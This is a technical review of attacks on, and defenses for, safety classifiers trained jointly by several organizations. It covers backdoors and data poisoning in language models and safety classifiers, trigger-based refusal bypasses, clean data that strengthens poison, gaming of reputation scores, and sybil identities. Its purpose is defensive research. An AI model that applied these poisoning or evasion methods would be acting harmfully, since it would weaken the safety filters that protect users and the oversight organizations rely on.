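Detecting malicious members doesn't help if the harmful examples are spread evenly across members. Noh and Baek (2025), in *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI*, gave 20 members data in which 30% of the answers were harmful, as might happen if companies trained on real conversations without checking them. On AdvBench, the share of harmless answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 99.6% to 72.5%. A robust rule that favors the majority could not have prevented this, because every member's data had the same fault.

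When each member first used a safety classifier to remove harmful examples, the result improved to 81.2%, and regular safety retraining of the shared model raised it to 96.2%. The classifier, Llama Guard 3, initially caught only 0.5% of the harmful answers in this data, but it caught 73.7% after further training on similar data.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of the harmful answers. The model's helpfulness also fell from 6.8 to 2.7 out of 10, which suggests that the training damaged it in other ways. Noh and Baek did not report a run with only the acceptable 70% of the data, so the contribution of the harmful 30% is unclear.

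### A pooled phishing classifier

The closest experiment to a pooled safety classifier is several years old. In *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (2024, first posted in 2022), Wang, Koyejo and colleagues trained a phishing detector across 100 members, 20 of them malicious. The coordinator chose 20 members in each of 20 rounds. The detector was a small neural network whose input was 45 numbers describing the sender's reputation, not the emails themselves.

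The attackers used a rare-input backdoor of the type in *Attack of the Tails*. They set one of the 45 numbers to a value that is unusual among phishing emails and labeled the altered emails as legitimate, so that any phishing email with that value would get through.

The backdoor worked 99.9% of the time under plain averaging, and just as often under Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and the robust learning rate. Norm clipping with added random noise did not help either. In every case the classifier still labeled 99.9% of ordinary emails correctly.

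A few defenses did better. FLTrust, with its trusted examples, reduced the attack's average success rate to 33.3%. A version of Multi-Krum that compares the directions of updates had the same average, but its reported variance is consistent with the attack succeeding completely in one of three runs and failing in the other two. FLIP stopped the attack in every run. It tries to reconstruct the attacker's trigger and trains the model to give correct answers when the trigger is present.

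The defense that Wang and colleagues designed also stopped the attack in every run. For each parameter, the coordinator calculates how far the members agree on the direction of the change:

**agreement = |members pushing up − members pushing down| / members taking part**

The coordinator leaves the parameter unchanged if the agreement is 0.6 or less, and otherwise applies the trimmed mean. With 20 members, at least 17 must push the same way for the parameter to change. Four attackers can therefore move a parameter only if at least 13 honest members push it in the same direction.

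The strict threshold has drawbacks. Four attackers could block every honest change by opposing it, because 16 members against four gives an agreement of exactly 0.6. Like the median, the rule would also ignore a lone specialist's change, because its agreement would be only 0.05.

The result did not carry over well to text. When the shared model classified the sentiment of tweets and 10% of members were malicious, the new rule cut the backdoor's success rate from 44.0% under plain averaging to 29.6%. Krum and the trimmed mean raised it to 76.6% and 64.0%. A modern safety classifier reads text and is thousands of times larger than the phishing network, so the tweet task may be a better guide to how it would behave than the phishing task's 45 numbers.

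### Does honest data dilute poison?

Research on models trained by a single organization gives little support to the hope that honest members' examples would protect a consortium's model simply by outnumbering the poisoned ones.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked on models of every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

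The same pattern appeared in safety training. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but added poisoned examples in which it complied if the request contained a trigger. How well this backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor, but only slowly.

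Small amounts of poisoned data can also compromise safety classifiers. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that about 32 poisoned examples could plant a backdoor in a classifier for dangerous biology questions, whether the training set held 8,000 examples or 33,000. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoning 1% of a safety classifier's training data caused false positive rates of up to 100% on targeted kinds of harmless prompts and false negative rates of up to 96%.

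A poisoning attack's success can depend on the share of the data that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attack in which 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

None of these experiments involved pooled training, which dilutes poison in one way. When one organization trains a model, every poisoned example changes the parameters at full strength. When ten equal members train it, the coordinator divides each member's change by ten. But a malicious member can train on the same poisoned examples in every round. Over 100 rounds, the reduced changes add up to about ten rounds at full strength if honest updates do not undo them, and honest updates barely affect a backdoor. If members have equal weights, honest members do not dilute the poison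 further by holding more examples.

### How clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned data that had little effect alone but created a backdoor when mixed with clean data of the same kind.

One of their experiments used a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labeled "7". The training data also included correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When the researchers added the patch to these other digits, the classifier labeled them "7" 9.8% of the time. That rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data. The patch almost always worked on 0 to 4, with or without the clean images, so the clean images spread an existing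 backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

This happens because every poisoned image has both the patch and the shape of a digit from 0 to 4, so either could be the reason for the label "7". The clean images have the same shapes with the correct labels, which leaves the patch as the only possible reason. Clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 don't rule out the shapes of 0 to 4, and adding 9,000 of them lowered the success rate to 6.2%.

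Clarke and colleagues got a more extreme result with the language model Qwen3 8B. To make the poisoned data, they told a copy of the model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. Every request for a list contained the name Michael, and the lists contained no German. Training on these lists alone never made the model answer in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written without the instruction, in response to requests with other names. After training on the combined data, the model answered in German in 72% of tests that mentioned Michael and in no other tests.

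Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple statistical model. The strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

**L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))**

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's reluctance to change its behavior in response to the task and to the trigger. With the values that the researchers chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 0.76, while unrelated clean examples leave it at 0.03.

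The effect appears only above a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 in the German experiment, and a large enough number can work without clean data. Clarke and colleagues tested only a digit classifier and two small language models, and they cite earlier studies in which clean data weakened poison or made no difference.

They did not test pooled training either, in which members combine their updates but not their data. But the honest members of a safety consortium would hold the kind of data that strengthened the backdoor, with the same task and format but no trigger. If the effect carries over to pooled training, a coordinator could test a malicious member's model separately, find it harmless, and still end up with a backdoor in the shared model, so it would have to test the combined model as well.

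### The missing experiment

The evidence on pooled training comes mostly from chat models, and the evidence on text-based safety classifiers comes from models that one organization trained. The phishing study used pooled training for a safety task, but its classifier did not take text as input. The BackFed comparison did not include a safety classifier.

The results on chat models may understate how well robust rules would limit widespread false labels in a classifier. Suppose a classifier gives a harmful prompt a 90% probability of being harmful. In standard training, the push on the classifier's score equals the label it is given minus its current estimate. An honest member labels the prompt harmful (1) and pushes the score up by 0.1. A malicious member labels it acceptable (0) and pushes the score down by 0.9. These pushes have opposite directions and very different sizes, unlike the similar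 updates that Ye and colleagues found.

This advantage would not extend to backdoors, because honest members have no prompts with the trigger and so their contributions do not counteract the false labels. The phishing results fit this reasoning.

No one appears to have published a test of a text-based safety classifier that several organizations train together while some of them attack it. A useful test would involve about ten organizations, all taking part in every training round, with different kinds of harmful content and somewhat different policies. One to three of them would attack, using both false labels and updates designed to get past the defense in use. The researchers would report false negatives, false positives and the success rate of backdoors separately. They would also compare the attacked classifier with the one each honest organization could have trained alone, since an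 organization that does better alone has no reason to join.

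## Do reputation scores keep bad contributors out?

Rules without memory, such as the median and Krum, treat a member that has sent bad updates for weeks the same as one with a clean record. A reputation score instead weights each member by its past behavior. Scores can sharply reduce the influence of a member whose updates repeatedly look wrong, but they do little about one whose updates pass inspection, because a score only summarizes past inspections.

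A reputation system repeats three steps:

1. The coordinator checks each update and marks it, for instance 1 for acceptable and 0 for suspicious.
2. It combines the new mark with the member's earlier marks to produce a score.
3. It uses the score to weight the member's next update.

Ordinary secure aggregation would make the first step impossible.

### How long the coordinator should remember

A simple score is the share of rounds in which a member behaved well:

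**score = good / (good + bad)**

If both counts start at one, a new member has a score of 0.5. After 20 good rounds its score is 21/22, or 0.95. Five bad rounds then lower it only to 21/27, or 0.78. In a group of ten where the other nine members stay honest, the attacker's share of the total weight drops from 10% to about 8%. It would take 20 bad rounds in total to bring the score back to 0.5.

The coordinator can make the score react faster by multiplying both counts by 0.8 before it adds each new round:

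| Member's record | All rounds count equally | Old rounds discounted by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 good rounds | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| then 3 bad rounds | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| then 3 good rounds | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The discounted score falls quickly after an attack but also recovers quickly. A member that attacks every fifth round would have a score of about 0.88 each time it attacked.

A short memory also makes the score noisier. Suppose the check flags an attacker in 60% of rounds and an honest member in 20%. Over 50 rounds, the attacker's share of unflagged rounds will typically be within 0.07 of 0.4, and the honest member's within 0.06 of 0.8. With the 0.8 discount, these typical errors grow to 0.16 and 0.13, and the attacker sometimes scores as high as the honest member.

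*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) makes scores fall faster than they rise. If a bad round lowers a score by 0.20 and a good one raises it by 0.05, an attacker needs four good rounds to make up for each bad one, so it can still attack in every fifth round. But an honest member's score will drift toward zero if the check wrongly flags it in more than a fifth of rounds. False alarms at that rate are common. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the detector FLDetector on five image datasets with no attackers present. FLDetector classified only 52% to 68% of members correctly and wrongly flagged the other 32% to 48%.

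### What the coordinator can measure

Many systems measure how far an update is from the others. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), for example, compares each update's direction with that of the trimmed mean, and its length with the median length. This needs no test data, but like robust rules, it penalizes honest specialists because their updates differ from the others.

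A second option is to compare members with their own past. FLARE checks whether a member's update points in the same direction as its earlier ones, and combines this with how far the update is from other members' updates and how regularly the member participates. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) checks whether a member's training error stops falling or suddenly jumps. Such checks could reveal that an intruder has taken over an honest company's servers, but a member that has poisoned its updates steadily since the first round would look consistent with its own past.

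The coordinator can also test updates on its own examples. *VARS-FL* (2026) adds up over time how much each member reduces the error on a test set, whereas FLTrust scores each round separately. Dou and colleagues generate 100 artificial examples from the early versions of the shared model instead of using real ones. When nobody attacked, the better version of their method classified at least 98% of members correctly.

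Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, can measure contribution more carefully. A member's Shapley value is the average change in test accuracy when it joins, taken over every order in which the members could join. Suppose members A and B have interchangeable data, so whichever joins first raises accuracy by 30 points and the other adds nothing. Member C knows about a rare harm and adds 10 points. A joins before B in half of the orders, so A and B get 15 points each, and C gets 10. If the test set has no examples of the rare harm, C gets nothing. For ten members, the coordinator would have to test 1,023 combinations of updates in each round, which is practical for a small classifier.

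*Secure-CHG* (2026) feeds measured contribution into a long-term trust score:

**weight = current contribution + λ × (member's trust − average trust)**

λ sets how much a member's history matters. However, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, warn that backdoors and careful model poisoning can manipulate both accuracy scores and Shapley values.

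Members can also rate one another by testing each other's updates on their own data. This covers more kinds of content than a single test set, but members must see each other's updates, which can leak private data.

### Reputation scores for a content classifier

Chu, Garcia-Recuero and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Federated Sensitive Topic Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, used reputation scores to protect a text classifier similar to a safety classifier. It runs in a browser extension that tells users when a web page concerns health, politics, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Users correct its labels, and their browsers send updates to a coordinator, which processes them in six steps:

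1. For each parameter, it finds the highest and lowest values that members sent. If they are more than 2 apart, it moves both inward by one standard deviation, and repeats this until the range is small enough.
2. It sorts the values, plots each against its rank, and fits a straight line. The slope comes from medians of the slopes between pairs of points, so a minority of extreme values has little effect on it.
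3. It measures each value's residual, meaning its distance from the line, and divides this by the typical residual. The value's confidence is 1 up to a certain cutoff and then falls in proportion to the distance. If confidence is 0.1 or less, which means the value is at least ten times as far out as the cutoff, the coordinator replaces it with the median and counts one bad observation against the member. Otherwise it counts a good one.
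4. It converts the counts into a score using subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three add up to 1, and half of the uncertainty counts in the member's favor.
5. It averages the scores from about the last ten rounds. Each round counts 39% less than the one after it.
6. It rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and uses them to weight the corrected updates.

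With the default settings, the formula in step 4 is

**score = (0.3 × good + 1) / (0.3 × good + 0.7 × bad + 2)**

This is the simple score from before, starting from one good and one bad observation, except that a bad observation counts more than twice as much as a good one and each observation is a parameter rather than a round. If the coordinator flags half of a member's 1,000 parameters, the member's score for that round is 0.30. If it flags 1% of them, the score is 0.97. A backdoor made of small shifts might trigger no flags, in which case step 3 would not correct it and step 4 would not penalize the member.

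The final score depends mostly on recent rounds. The latest round makes up about 40% of it, but that share falls to 3% after five more rounds. Even in an honest group, step 6 can heavily penalize a small difference in score. If nine members score 0.99 and one scores 0.97, the member with 0.97 gets no weight.

Chu and colleagues tested the system with ten simulated users, three of them malicious, over 100 rounds. In one attack, the malicious users labeled health pages as non-sensitive. In the other, they used ten words common on health pages as a backdoor trigger. Under the first attack, reputation weighting was at least 1.4% more accurate than every other method tested, including the median, the trimmed mean, FoolsGold and FLTrust. Under the second, it was at least 3.5% more accurate. It also had the lowest attack success rate when the share of malicious users varied from 10% to 50%. The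 other methods' average success rates under the backdoor attack were at least 72% higher.

Without an attack, it reached 82.1% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for the trimmed mean and 79.9% for the median, so the protection did not reduce accuracy.

These were good results for 2022, but both attacks only poisoned data, and they predate adaptive triggers such as A3FL and IBA. Chu and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows the method still can't optimize against it, because calculating the score requires everyone's updates. But attackers may only need an approximate score, which they could estimate from their own data, as in *A Little Is Enough*.

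In a trial with 50 real users, the system learned to recognize pages about COVID-19 with 80.4% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for the older central classifier, which was trained on data from before the pandemic. Most users ended with middling reputations, and a few had very low ones. Chu and colleagues attribute the spread to different ideas of what counts as sensitive, so the scores reflected disagreement at least as much as bad faith. Their four privacy experts also agreed only moderately on what counts as sensitive.

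### Combining history with a check in every round

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, a 2025 method, combines a member's record with a check of its latest update. Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, start from the geometric median of all the updates. An update gets a mark of 1 if it is within a distance of 3 from that point and 0 if it is more than 7 away, with a gradual decline in between. The score is a moving average:

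**new score = ρ × old score + (1 − ρ) × latest mark**

With ρ = 0.8, this behaves like the discounted score in the table above once a member has a long record. The member's weight is its score multiplied by its latest mark, so an obviously bad update has no effect even if its sender has a perfect record.

Sheikhi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect attacks in 5G network traffic, with seven of the ten members malicious. The full method reached 98.7% accuracy, compared with 84.8% using only the check on the latest update and 78.5% using only the reputation score. A score alone reacts too slowly. If a member keeps 90% of its score after each failed check (ρ = 0.9), it still has 59% of its original score after failing five rounds in a row. Among the older rules, Bulyan did best at 96.2%, while the median reached 71.2% and Krum 23.7%. Sheikhi and colleagues call all these improvements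 statistically significant, but six of their nine p-values are above the usual limit of 0.05.

No method can survive a malicious majority by comparing updates alone. The success against a 70% majority looks like an exception, as does another result from Chu and colleagues, whose system cut the weights of the eight malicious members in a group of ten to zero by the second round. But the attackers in the 5G test used a mixture of methods, including random noise, reversed updates and wrong labels, so they probably did not form a consistent group. A coordinated majority could pull the geometric median toward its own updates, and the honest members would then lose their reputations. Accuracy also depended on the settings, falling to between 55% and 73% when the upper distance limit was raised from 7 to 20.

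### Why the score depends on the check behind it

Bouchiha and Blanc measured how well several checks detect attackers and then simulated the reputations that would result. They trained image classifiers with 20 members, six of them malicious. The table gives their results for A3FL backdoors in a traffic-sign classifier, with data divided unevenly among members.

| Check | Attackers caught | Honest members flagged | Attackers' average score | Honest members' average score |
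|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test data (AutoDFL) | 53% | 28% | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Similarity to a reference model (SSMTD) | 97% | 47% | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| FLAME | 97% | 38% | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| DeepSight | 0% | 0% | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Multi-Krum | 96% | 26% | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Neighbor mixing, then Multi-Krum | 95% | 24% | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| The same, with reputation weights | 96% | 23% | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The reputation scores largely follow the detection rates. With the accuracy check, reputation weighting would reduce the six attackers' combined share of the weight only from 30% to about 18%. That check caught just 18% of attackers using Neurotoxin backdoors when members had similar data. In the last two rows, reputation weights added almost nothing to a check that already worked well.

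The simulation also assumes that every honest member is equally likely to fail the check in each round, so false alarms average out over many rounds and lower all honest scores slightly. In practice, the check may flag the same atypical members, such as specialists, every time. If a quarter of honest members failed every round and the rest never did, the average honest score would still be about 0.75, but the scores of those who failed would approach zero as rounds accumulated.

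### How members can cheat the system

A member can behave well to build trust and then attack. Sheikhi and colleagues concede that their method may be vulnerable to such "on-off" attacks, as are the simpler versions of Safe-FedLLM's scores.

Bouchiha and Blanc tested attackers who waited until round 30 or round 60. Multi-Krum still caught at least 98% of them, and the backdoor's success rate stayed below 10%. This suggests that a good check in every round can stop a late attack regardless of the attacker's reputation. But waiting raised the share of honest members that Multi-Krum flagged, from 7% to 26%. Bouchiha and Blanc think this happened because the attackers had more time to blend in. A simpler explanation is that Multi-Krum rejected seven of the 20 updates in every round. Before the attack, all seven came from members who were behaving normally. Once six attackers were active, six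 of the seven could come from them.

A member with a ruined reputation can leave and return under a new name. In the post-quantum framework, every member starts with a score of 1, so a new identity would restore full trust. FLARE starts members at 0.5, which still benefits an attacker whose score has dropped to 0.1. A lower starting score would deter this but would also delay contributions from real newcomers. FLARE's threat model assumes that members cannot forge identities. The conference slides for *Securing Federated Sensitive Topic Classification against Poisoning Attacks* acknowledge that an attacker could open many new accounts, each for a single attack, and leave real-world identity checks to future work. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) notes that identity-based cryptography gives stronger protection against attackers who reconnect.

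Sheikhi and colleagues point out that peer ratings allow collusion. Suppose three of ten members plant a backdoor that the other seven cannot detect. The honest members rate everyone 1, while the three attackers rate each other 1 and everyone else 0. Each attacker then averages 1.0 and each honest member 0.67, which raises the attackers' combined weight from 30% to 39%. Using the median rating instead would give everyone a score of 1, which would return the attackers' weight to 30% but not reduce it further.

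An attacker with an undetectable backdoor doesn't need any of these tricks. If its updates pass the check, its score rises in every round that it strengthens the backdoor.

### Where scores help

Reputation scores are most useful when a member keeps sending bad updates that the check can detect, and sends them under the same name. These updates might be random noise, reversed updates or the result of a programming error that swaps two labels. Even a weak check can identify such a member after enough rounds.

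Reputation scores also suit cases where a contributor's data are persistently poor. *FedAgain* (2026) uses trust weights to train a model that identifies kidney stones when some hospitals' images may be corrupted or of low quality. A hospital gets more weight if its model has a low error and stays reasonably close to the shared one. In one worked example, the better of two hospitals has 50% more influence on the next version of the shared model. The other hospital still contributes, which is appropriate if its data are merely worse.

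Dou and colleagues advise against expelling members automatically. Their system ignores a suspicious update only for that round, since attackers may not attack every time and a permanent ban could remove honest members by mistake. A consortium of known organizations can also investigate when a company's score drops sharply, such as from 0.95 to 0.5 within a few rounds. The coordinator can ask the company's engineers whether they have a bug, an intruder, or a new kind of harmful content on their platform.

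## Can one attacker pose as many members?

Robust rules and reputation scores both depend on each member being a separate organization. An attacker who joins under several names gets several votes. Researchers call these false identities sybils. A consortium can keep sybils out by checking who controls each applicant, as well as whether the applicant exists.

### Why an open group cannot count its members

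In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked how a computer on a network can tell whether two parties that contact it are really different. The computer can rely on a trusted authority, run its own tests, or let parties it has already accepted vouch for others. Douceur showed that tests and vouching fail except under conditions that large open systems cannot realistically meet.

If each applicant must solve a hard puzzle within a time limit, an attacker with 20 times the computing power of the weakest legitimate applicant can pass under 20 names. In a safety consortium, a puzzle easy enough for a child-safety hotline to solve would not hinder a large technology company. The tests must also run at the same time, or the attacker can pass under one name and then reuse the same computers for the next.

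Vouching has a similar weakness. If two sponsors are enough to admit an applicant, two malicious members can admit any number of sybils. A consortium that wants to withstand three malicious members therefore needs at least four sponsors per applicant. Sponsors must also coordinate when they test applicants. If ten honest members run their tests at different times and any two can admit an applicant, an attacker with minimal resources can present a different name to each pair and gain five identities.

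Sybils, the fake members that one attacker controls, undermine every guarantee that depends on an honest majority. If an attacker joins a group of ten honest members under ten names, it makes up half of the group, and no rule that only compares updates can guarantee anything. Fewer names are often enough. For example, if the coordinator discards the two highest and two lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest, three sybils sending −5,000 leave one of those values in the average.

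Douceur put the loss into a formula. If a system tolerates a malicious share φ of identities, and each attacker can present g of them, it tolerates a malicious share of only φ/g of the parties behind them. A rule that withstands 40% malicious members would withstand about 10% malicious organizations if each could join four times. (The exact figure is 14%, because the extra names also enlarge the group.)

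Limits on each member's weight don't solve the problem, because the same member can register twice.

### FoolsGold and the members it penalizes

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) showed that an attack can succeed with only two sybils. Ten honest members, each holding images of only one digit, trained a simple digit classifier. The attacker's sybils held images of 1 labeled as 7. With one sybil, the finished model misclassified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. A second sybil raised that to 96.2%, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

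Two sybils were enough because only one honest member had images of the digit 1. The sybils outnumbered that member two to one, and the other nine honest members had no images of 1 to correct the error.

Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold on the assumption that sybils share a goal and therefore send similar updates. The coordinator does the following:

1. It adds up all the updates that each member has sent so far.
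2. It calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of totals and finds each member's highest similarity to anyone else.
3. It "pardons" members that resemble a more suspicious one. If member A's highest similarity is lower than member B's, the coordinator reduces A's similarity to B in proportion.
4. It subtracts each member's highest remaining similarity from 1, then divides the results by the largest of them. The most distinctive member now has a value of 1.
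5. It converts each value a into a weight and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1:

**weight = ln(a / (1 − a)) + 0.5**

The last step gives most members either no weight, if their value is below about 0.38, or full weight, if it is above about 0.62.

Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95, and the most distinctive honest member has a similarity of at most 0.2 with any other member. Step 4 gives the sybils a value of 0.05/0.8, or 0.06, so they get no weight, while the honest member gets full weight. But two honest banks that see the same phishing campaigns might have a similarity of 0.75. Their value would be 0.25/0.8, or 0.31, so they would get no weight either. Pardoning wouldn't help them, because they are equally suspicious.

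FoolsGold can wrongly discount honest members for resembling one another, whereas the median and Krum discount a member that differs from the rest. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, point out that honest members can build up similar update histories. In *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022), a study of backdoors in models that classify graphs, FoolsGold gave honest members such low weights that the model failed at its main task. The malicious updates differed enough from one another to escape detection.

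When its assumption holds, FoolsGold can withstand far more sybils than any majority rule. It stopped 990 sybils from overpowering ten honest members in the digit test. It did worst against a single attacker, because it detects attackers by their resemblance to one another. Fung and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum.

They also tested FoolsGold against attackers who knew how it worked. Two sybils can disguise their similarity by adding random noise to one update and subtracting the same noise from the other, which leaves the sum unchanged. FoolsGold resisted this on the digits data when it compared only the parameters that mattered most to the model. Sybils can also hold back their poisoned updates until their histories look sufficiently different. To keep the similarity between sybils below 0.01, an attacker needed at least ten of them for every honest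 member with opposing data, which is a serious obstacle only if accounts are hard to get.

Sybils can also prolong training. In a 2020 follow-up, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, five sybils joined ten honest members and kept the model from settling, so training never met its stopping condition. Multi-Krum failed to prevent this when the coordinator set it to remove only two updates.

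### A test of identity checks among hospitals

In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) compared these defenses with a check on who may take part. They divided the records of 546,028 hospital admissions unevenly among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a small neural network to predict whether a patient would die in the hospital. Between 2 and 15 sybils joined from round 10 of the 50 training rounds, making up 17% to 60% of the group.

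The study measured AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing scores 0.5, and a score well below that means the model ranks patients backwards. Without an attack, plain averaging scored 0.874.

Tertulino and colleagues tried three kinds of sybil. Identical sybils all sent the same random numbers. Adaptive sybils each added their own noise to those numbers. Label-flipping sybils trained on genuine records with every label reversed, so their updates were normal in size.

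The median, the trimmed mean and Krum worked well while sybils were in the minority. With five identical sybils, the median scored 0.892 and plain averaging scored 0.568. The researchers helped these rules by supplying the number of sybils. The table shows the AUC with ten sybils, half of the group, unless it states a different number of sybils.

| Defense | Identical | Adaptive | Label-flipping |
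|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | below 0.5 | 0.790 | 0.191 |
| Krum | below 0.5 | 0.897 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.464 (five sybils) | 0.892 |
| Identity check, then plain mean | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

Against identical sybils, the median produced a useless model that gave every patient the same score. Norm clipping still scored 0.880 because it shortened the random updates, which were unusually long. Its score fell to 0.435 when sybils reached 60%, and to 0.202 against ten label-flipping sybils.

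FoolsGold held at 0.888 against identical sybils even when they made up 60% of the group. It gives less weight to members that closely resemble one another, and the adaptive sybils exploited this by adding noise, which lowered their similarity to one another from 1 to about 0.5. The honest hospitals were more alike than that because they were all learning the same medical patterns, so FoolsGold reduced their weight instead. Five adaptive sybils held about a third of the weight in round 10 and all of it by round 26.

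The amount of noise determined which defense failed. With much less noise, ten sybils still reduced the median to a constant score, but FoolsGold scored 0.893. An attacker who knows the coordinator's rule can choose the noise accordingly.

The simulated hospitals all used records from one hospital system. Data would probably differ more between real organizations, which might help FoolsGold detect sybils but would make the median less accurate.

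### How the identity check works

The check, or "identity gate", relies on an issuer such as a licensing board, a health ministry or the consortium's own governing body. It has four steps:

1. The issuer examines a hospital's license and accreditation. If they are genuine, it signs a digital credential that links the hospital to a cryptographic key and has an expiry date.
2. A registry on a blockchain, a shared record that no single member controls, lists the hospital as authorized.
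3. In every round, the hospital uses its key to post a digital fingerprint of its update to the registry.
4. The coordinator uses only updates that match a fingerprint from an authorized hospital.

The gate refused all 15,785 fingerprints that sybils tried to post during training, so accuracy stayed at its normal level whatever the sybils sent. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows from the design. The experiment showed that the software enforces the list, but it did not test whether a ministry can recognize a fake hospital, because the simulated issuer never made a mistake. A careless or corrupt issuer would let sybils back in.

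The gate also does not check what an authorized member sends. When the largest hospital reversed its own labels, the gate followed by plain averaging had a mean AUC of 0.746 over three runs, one of which fell to 0.480. When the two largest hospitals did so, the mean was 0.411. Using the median instead of plain averaging gave 0.894 and 0.893 in the two cases, so the attack had no visible effect. The gate kept attackers in the minority, and the median could then limit their influence. Tertulino and colleagues recommend this combination, though they did not test it against insiders who conspire, plant backdoors or lie about the size of their datasets.

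A consortium may not need the blockchain. At the prices Tertulino and colleagues assumed, it would cost about $28 per round on the main Ethereum network and $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Ordinary digital certificates, checked by the coordinator, would exclude sybils just as well for almost nothing. The blockchain's advantage is that every member can audit the record of admissions. Even with the blockchain, members must trust the coordinator to combine the authorized updates correctly.

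### Open admission with a starting reputation

Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, tried to limit sybils in a project that anyone can join by giving participants reputation scores. Each new identity starts at 0.5, and proven honest participants rise above 0.85. With no central coordinator, participants vote on whether to accept each new version of the model, and their scores determine the weight of their votes.

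In one test, 300 sybils joined 1,000 honest participants. If sybils scored 0.5 and honest participants scored 0.85, the sybils would have 15% of the voting weight, instead of the 23% they would have if all votes counted equally. The group made the right decision about a new model 84.2% of the time. It did so 62.8% of the time when newcomers had to solve a computing puzzle instead, and 47.6% when votes depended on a fixed stake. The test did not measure how much sybils could damage the model by sending poisoned updates.

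A starting score of 0.5 is only a modest handicap, since seventeen new identities have the same total weight as ten established members with scores of 0.85. The system therefore makes newcomers wait 100 cycles before they can coordinate aggregation or vote on the most important decisions. The wait also makes it less attractive to rejoin under a new name to clear a bad score. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also mentions limiting how many new members can join in each round.

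Waiting periods do not stop fake members (sybils) that behave well first and attack later. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which they call "reputation farming", but leave analyzing it to future work.

### What a consortium should check

A small consortium can run identity checks that would be impractical in an open network. Levine, Shields and Margolin point out in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* that a trusted authority can eliminate sybils only if it ensures that each party has exactly one identity, which in practice takes manual work. That work would be slow and costly for millions of phones but manageable for ten organizations.

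The consortium should find out who ultimately controls each applicant and give each controlling owner one vote. A company register can show that an applicant legally exists, but a parent company could enroll four real subsidiaries, or set up shell companies, and obtain valid credentials for all of them.

The coordinator could give each owner one vote by averaging the updates of all members with the same owner before applying a robust rule. Suppose a group has eight independent members and four subsidiaries of one malicious company. The attacker controls four of 12 votes before this averaging and one of nine afterwards. A trimmed mean that discards one value from each end would then be enough to meet the formal limit.

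An honest company's game platform and messaging app may see very different abuse, but the rule merges their updates, which reduces the influence of both. The consortium also has to repeat the check over time, since one member may buy another.

**Hidden owners are harder to find.** An attacker can put a shell company in someone else's name. The consortium can ask for things that are expensive to fake, such as several years of audited accounts, a product with real users, and engineers who can answer questions about their data. It can also charge for membership. Levine and colleagues found that recurring fees deter sybils better than one-time fees, because the attacker has to keep paying for every identity. But an attacker may need only two or three sybils in a group of ten, and a fee high enough to deter a government or a large company would also exclude most nonprofits.

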